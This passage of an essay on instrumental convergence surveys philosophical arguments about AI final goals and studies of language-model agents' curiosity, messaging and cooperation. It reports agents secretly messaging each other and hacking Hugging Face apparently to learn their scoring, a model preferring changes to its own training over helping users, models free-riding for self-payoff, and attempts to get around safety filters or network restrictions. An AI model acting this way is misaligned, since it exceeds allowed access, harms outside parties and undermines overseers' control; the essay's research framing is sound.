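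A more recent proposal about AI character comes from the philosopher Will MacAskill, who told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he favours giving AIs "prosocial drives" instead of having them promote a particular moral view. For example, developers could train AIs to help users reflect on their own values. Such drives could still go wrong in training if, for instance, a drive to help turned into a desire for thanks.

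Mijic suggested that we choose final goals by finding what nearly all agents would seek as a means to other goals. Yudkowsky objected that travelling is useful to nearly every intelligent agent, so someone who followed this rule would drive around with no destination. He also said that the rule counts the same benefit twice. If chocolate is worth 10 to you and driving to the shop takes effort worth 3, the trip is worth 7. If you also value driving for its own sake, at 5, the trip seems worth 12, and driving around with no chocolate to buy seems worth 2.

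Because of the same sum, the AI kept the waterworks running after it no longer needed the townspeople. Valuing a car journey for its own sake is pointless, but we would want an AI that supplied our water to value doing so for its own sake. Yudkowsky's objection therefore doesn't rule out turning a means into an end, but it does show that we need a better reason for choosing a particular means than its usefulness to most agents.

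Yudkowsky suspected that Mijic had picked goals that appeal to humans, such as creativity, and ignored the others that his rule would allow. One of these is getting rid of rival agents, and an agent that valued this for its own sake might keep fighting even when it had more to lose than to gain.

Mijic's rule also persuades only those who already think it matters what most agents want. An AI that wants paperclips would have no reason to adopt it. Mijic later agreed that the criticism was "largely correct". He said he wouldn't use a new philosophical idea to write an AI's goals and would rather give it the values people already have.

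Under his rule, all three drives could survive in useless forms. An AI might conduct surveys nobody needed, send messages nobody read and give help nobody wanted. Waser's approach at least aims to preserve the desire to contribute, which is the drive people would need most. That desire would protect people if designers described it well and the AI had no stronger goal that gave it a reason to get around the desire.

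### Whether intelligence leads to moral goals

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that a superintelligence might become moral even if nobody builds morality in. He starts by noting that most goals are vague. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible must decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could use because the AI had turned all the paper and people into more clips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the AI must learn what its final goal is.

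Petersen argues that an AI can correct its final goal by looking for the version that fits best with its other aims and beliefs. One objection is that any standard for correcting a final goal would seem to be the real final goal. He thinks this standard, coherence, is substantial enough to guide the AI's reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

The AI's goals must also fit with those of its future selves. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays doesn't meet this requirement, because he does care when Tuesday comes. If he books a painful operation for a Tuesday, he may have to hire people to force him to go. Software can easily copy and change itself, so an AI will see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that shares its goals.

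Petersen thinks the same is true when the AI looks back at its designers. It would ask why they wanted paperclips, and so make useful ones. It would find no sharp line between its designers' goals and other people's either, and would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which he thinks plausibly is ethical reasoning.

He gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, because every step in his argument has to be right. Five independent steps that are each 80 per cent likely have about a 33 per cent chance of all being right. He also accepts that the argument may not cover an AI with a very simple goal. Programmers might specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size so exactly that the AI would have nothing left to learn about its goal.

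The step from an AI's own goals to its designers' goals seems the weakest. People who learn that natural selection shaped their desires don't usually feel obliged to have more children. An AI might similarly understand why its designers wanted paperclips without adopting their goals.

Dung makes a similar distinction in reply to other philosophers who connect intelligence with morality. One of them, Peter Railton, suggests that learning about the world and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Dung allows that a superintelligence might be the best at moral reasoning, but argues that it could still not want to act on its conclusions.

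Some philosophers believe that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motive to do it. Dung replies that, on this view, an AI that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips isn't making a sincere moral judgement, which doesn't make the AI any less dangerous.

Thorstad argues that even imperfect moral learning would lead a superintelligence to conclude that eliminating itself would be better than disempowering humanity. If Dung is right, the AI might reach this conclusion and ignore it, unless the learning also shaped what it wanted.

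Dung's argument doesn't fully answer Petersen, though. Dung imagines an AI that already has a definite goal and judges everything by it, while Petersen's AI is still working out what its goal is. Dung's evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers can train a program to maximise almost any reward, however meaningless. For example, some programs have learned to collect points in video games by moving in circles instead of playing properly.

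But Dung leaves open whether developers could use such a wide variety of rewards to train an AI that can handle many complex tasks in the real world. If they couldn't, a superintelligence might need more complicated goals, which would give Petersen's kind of reasoning more to apply to. If that reasoning led where Petersen thinks it might, the desire to contribute would survive in its broadest form, and the AI would take everyone's goals into account, including those of people it had no use for. Petersen estimates that this is less likely than not.

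## What trained AI systems do when they can learn, message and cooperate

Since 2025, several teams have recorded how language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, behave when they can look for information, exchange messages or play games in which helping others means giving something up.

A model that asks a question or shares its points may be imitating the people in its training text. Its developers may have rewarded it for being helpful, or the prompt may have suggested the behaviour. The model may also have worked out that the behaviour serves some goal, and only this last explanation would support the idea of a convergent instrumental goal. One way to check is to make the behaviour useless and see whether it stops.

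### Agents without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google without a task and recorded what they did. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and ended each cycle by writing a note to itself for the next one. The models could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who answered but didn't start conversations.

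Seven of the 18 agents started projects, four experimented on themselves, and the other seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. For one project, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 studied how ants find routes and invented an algorithm in which simulated ants also mark paths to avoid. It wrote a program to test the idea but couldn't run it, so it traced the code step by step and found four bugs. In one of the self-experiments, a Gemini agent predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by rereading its notes instead, and called this a "fascinating result".

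The agents showed this apparent curiosity after people had told them to explore. The prompt described each model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. When the Gemini agent tried to find out its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it.

The models also had little opportunity to learn, because they could question the operator but not consult the outside world. Most of their research therefore rearranged what they had absorbed in training. They had no goal, so no discovery could improve a decision. By Good's theorem, the information therefore had no value for their decisions, so the experiment can't show a desire to learn as a means to something else.

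The experiment may show the models' habits, which differed. All six runs with OpenAI's models produced projects, while all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. The o3 agents sent the operator an average of 0.7 messages per run, and the Claude Sonnet 4 agents sent 8.3. Every model got the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain these differences. Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for the behaviour. But the companies presumably train on much of the same writing, so the later stages of training probably matter too.

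None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after the session ended. This is only weak evidence against the usual instrumental drives, because an agent with no goal has no use for extra capabilities, and ten cycles is a short time.

### Which tasks models choose

Anthropic (2025) tested Claude Opus 4's preferences more directly, as reported in the system card published with the model. It gave the model pairs of options, some of which included doing nothing, and told it to complete whichever task it preferred. The model ranked 87.2 per cent of harmful tasks below doing nothing, compared with 7.9 per cent of tasks with a positive impact. It also favoured tasks that let it do as it liked and, slightly, easier tasks.

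Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a larger test with 3,600 tasks. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more strongly than any earlier model in the comparison, and it was the only one with a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more freedom. Given a choice between designing a cheap water filter and an art installation about how an animal senses the world, it chose the art. It accepted that the filter was more useful but found the art "genuinely captivating". Opus 4 had ranked both tasks among its favourites.

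Training for helpfulness doesn't fully explain these choices. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to pick the more helpful task in each pair, the resulting ranking correlated at only 0.48 with its ordinary preferences. Most other rewordings of the question gave correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. The model seemed to prefer novel and complex tasks whatever the subject. It favored inventing a new kind of music or mathematics as strongly as inventing a language, but favored the language task much less when it was reduced to writing a vocabulary list.

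This is the best evidence so far of something like intrinsic curiosity in a language model, but a second test conflicts with it. Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, assessed two earlier versions of Mythos Preview and found that, among harmless tasks, the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices. The model said it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. Anthropic's test also asked the model to choose, not just to give an opinion, so the two results are hard to reconcile unless the different model versions or sets of tasks explain the difference.

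A model's statements about its own curiosity are even weaker evidence. Mythos Preview told Eleos that its identity lay in its values, particularly curiosity, honesty and care. Eleos found that the model's behaviour and beliefs closely matched Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses in training. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly concludes in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that another Claude model seems to have learned to give approved answers about itself.

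Eleos also came close to testing what happens when a task becomes useless. Mythos Preview had said it was reluctant to write upbeat corporate prose. It wrote such prose without protest when told to, but declined many of these tasks once it learned that the user didn't care whether they were done. We would expect this if the model wrote the prose only to satisfy the user. However, it was willing to do other mundane tasks for an equally indifferent user, which looks more like a habit of following instructions.

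Its willingness to help also depended on what it had to give up. Anthropic asked the model to choose between saving a user several hours and getting a change it had suggested to its own situation, such as a say in its training. It chose the change between 59 and 91 per cent of the time, depending on the wording, but only 12 per cent of the time when the alternative was preventing a minor harm, such as someone being insulted. These choices were hypothetical, so neither answer had consequences for the model.

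### Copies in conversation

For the Opus 4 card, Anthropic also had two copies of the model talk to each other, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90 per cent of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or silence. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

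Anthropic says it didn't intentionally train the model to do this. The same behaviour appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests, even though those tests gave the model a specific task or role.

The conversations are poor evidence that the models want to communicate in order to achieve other goals. Two copies of the same model start with the same knowledge, so neither has much to tell the other, and a page of spirals conveys almost nothing. An agent that talked only to achieve something would have stopped, but these copies couldn't leave. When Anthropic let them end the conversation, they typically did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage. Much of the talk may therefore have happened only because a chat model has to answer every message.

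The copies don't seem to have been pursuing what they liked best either. In the test of task preferences, Opus 4's favourites included writing a guide to building a water filter and designing a deep-sea creature. The copies could have done these tasks together, but they nearly always talked about consciousness. One plausible explanation is that each copy picks up the mood of the last reply and exaggerates it a little, so a slight leaning towards warmth and philosophy grows over thirty turns.

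There is more direct evidence that training contributes. Mythos Preview often generates statements of uncertainty about its own experience, including in conversations between copies. Anthropic traced these statements with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a particular output, and often found material about Claude's character, especially text about whether models are conscious. *Model Welfare Assessment*, a summary of the card, also lists a reduction in spiritual behaviour compared with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If spiritual behaviour were useful for almost any goal, it should not fade so easily from one model to the next.

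### A social network for agents

Agents also exchange messages on a much larger scale. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook, a website where AI agents post, comment and vote while people only watch. The site had more than two million registered agents.

According to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), the number of interactions grew with network size at about the same rate as in human networks. But attention was concentrated, with the top 10 per cent of agents receiving nearly half of all incoming interactions. Well-connected agents also tended to interact with poorly connected ones.

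People usually set agents up to talk, so this much activity doesn't necessarily show that agents like to. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists the agents that most often link others together, with their self-descriptions. The first and third promote the same culture magazine. Others help agents issue cryptocurrency tokens or send each other tips. These agents post as a means to the ends stated in their descriptions, and those ends probably came from their owners.

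Some of the messages may not come from agents. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of Moltbook, cites an analysis by the security company Wiz that describes Moltbook in its title as a social network "any human can control". A better test of the agents' own inclinations would be to give some agents no purpose and no audience and see whether they kept posting.

### Messages that served a purpose

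The clearest case of agents using messages as a means to an end is an accident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI studying it and found that the agents had exchanged messages without authorisation. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying to understand how their work was scored.

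The agents were supposed to work separately, and each might have known something useful to the others. They communicated and cooperated, apparently to understand the scoring better, and a company outside the group was harmed as a result. The theory of arbitrary goals would lead us to expect this pattern, in which AIs help one another and harm someone else. Politeness and the habit of answering don't explain it very well.

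This is only one incident, and the investigators had to infer the motive afterwards. They had no comparison group of similar agents that had nothing to gain from knowing how the scoring worked. Training may also have made these agents unusually interested in scores, since developers use scores to decide which behaviour to reward.

### Sharing with a group

Economic games offer more control because researchers can calculate what each choice is worth. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game in which four players each have 100 points and decide whether to keep them or put them into a common pot. The pot doubles and the players share it equally. If all four contribute, each ends up with 200. But a player who contributes gets back only 50 of her 100 points, so in a single round she would earn more by keeping them.

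Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. They ran the game 100 times with each.

| Models compared | Ordinary model contributes | Reasoning model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

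When GPT-4o had to reason in 15 steps, it contributed only 33 per cent of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also reduced contributions, by about 58 per cent.

In another experiment, groups of four played ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. But GPT-4o gradually contributed less, so everyone earned less.

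*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in a more complicated game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, each copy had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. Each copy also chose each round between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group whose members could not. The next table counts a copy as free-riding in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

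| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Most of these figures are averages of five runs, but the one for o3-mini with high reasoning comes from a single run. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their game on an experiment in which people contributed about 18.3 tokens. Those people relied mainly on punishment, whereas all the models preferred to give rewards.

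Reasoning didn't make every model selfish. Claude kept contributing when it reasoned, and o3-mini contributed more on average at higher reasoning settings. DeepSeek-V3 usually kept its points in Li and Shirado's game but never free-rode in the other team's game, so the rules and wording matter too. Both teams tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Neither team told the models what to aim for. An agent needs a goal before it can reason about means, and some of the models supplied their own. When o1-mini contributed nothing, its stated reason was that this would maximise its own payoff. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o listed five steps for making the decision, and the last included protecting its own interests. A model with such a goal would keep its points in a single round, as the theory of cooperation predicts. A model with the goal of helping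 the group could reason just as carefully and contribute everything.

Generosity can also come from a mistake. Llama's explanation for one round was that contributing all 20 tokens would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. But in a group of seven, each token it contributed would return only about 0.23 tokens to it. Contributing could still leave Llama better off if the other players rewarded it or punished free riders, and its explanation did include rewards. A player would gain about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them, but would lose 18 if the others spent six tokens on punishing it.

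Li and Shirado suggest that ordinary models give readily because developers train them to behave well towards people, which fits the results for most of those models. They trace the greed of reasoning models partly to techniques that researchers developed for poker, in which one player's gain is another's loss. This link is more speculative, and training on any problem with a single score to maximise might have the same effect.

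### Changing the goal

If a behaviour is a convergent means, it should appear under many different goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) looks for such behaviour in versions of the model OLMo-3 saved at different stages of training. One task asks the model to organise a climate conference that does as much as possible for climate action, and another asks it to make a team of three as productive as possible over five days. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of intermediate goals that nobody requested.

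The instructions to the second model give self-preservation, acquiring resources, deception and avoiding shutdown as examples, and don't mention learning, communicating or helping. A model that consulted its team and told everybody the truth could therefore score close to zero, even if doing so was very useful for its goal. Tests of this kind can't measure how common the friendlier drives are.

How often models show instrumentally convergent behaviour depends heavily on the prompt. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) ended each prompt with a short passage that either encouraged or discouraged such behaviour. In the larger of two models trained to follow instructions, the rate was 79 percentage points lower with the discouraging passage than with the encouraging one, falling to low single digits. In the larger model without that training, the difference was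 only 35 points. Behaviour that looks like a drive may therefore often be the model following instructions, which it learned to do late in its training.

More realistic tests find less of this behaviour. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) took 168 samples from each model and found that models broke instructions for instrumental reasons relatively rarely, and not necessarily as part of a strategy against people. In 2026, Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5 and found that fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model's responses included attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service. These attempts served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own.

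If models pursue instrumental goals mainly to complete their current task, they probably ask questions, send messages and do favours for the same reason. In that case, a model will help the people its task requires it to help, and how it treats everyone else will depend on its training and instructions.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could use the crate of apples or pears from the discussion of Good's theorem to test whether a model learns as a means to its goal. A model that gets a point for a correct label should pay for a reading from the 80 per cent scanner, but not for a single reading from the 55 per cent one. Researchers could then reverse the goal by giving the point for a wrong label. Each reading would be worth the same as before, so a model that learned as a means would buy the same readings. A model that paid for the useless single reading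 from the 55 per cent scanner would show a habit or a mistake.

Researchers could do the same with Li and Shirado's game. If the pot grew fivefold instead of doubling, a player would get back 125 points for every 100 it contributed, so even a selfish player would contribute. If the model's goal were to finish with as few points as possible, it should contribute when the pot doubles and refuse when it grows fivefold. To test communication, researchers could give the model information that a colleague needs and vary whether sharing it helps or harms the model's own task. In an experiment described earlier, telling models to maximise their own payoff hardly changed how much they revealed, which suggests that habit would explain much of the result.

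| Why the model might do it | What researchers should see |
|---|---|
| It imitates human text | The behaviour appears before developers train the model as an assistant |
| Developers rewarded helpfulness | The behaviour grows during that training and continues when it doesn't serve the model's task |
| The prompt suggests it | The behaviour disappears when the wording is neutral |
| It is a means to a goal | The behaviour stops when it is useless and changes when the goal requires something else |

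Several of these explanations could be true at once, so researchers would need to change one thing at a time. Comparing saved versions of a model from different stages of training, like those of OLMo-3, would help separate the effects of imitation from those of later rewards.

A goal in a prompt is also not the same as a final goal. A model that reads "finish with as few points as possible" may just act as it expects a character with that aim to act. To get closer to Tarsney's random agents, researchers would have to train many copies of a model with different rewards and see how many asked questions, shared information and helped others in situations their training hadn't covered. This would be feasible with small models, but they might not plan well enough to discover that other people are useful.
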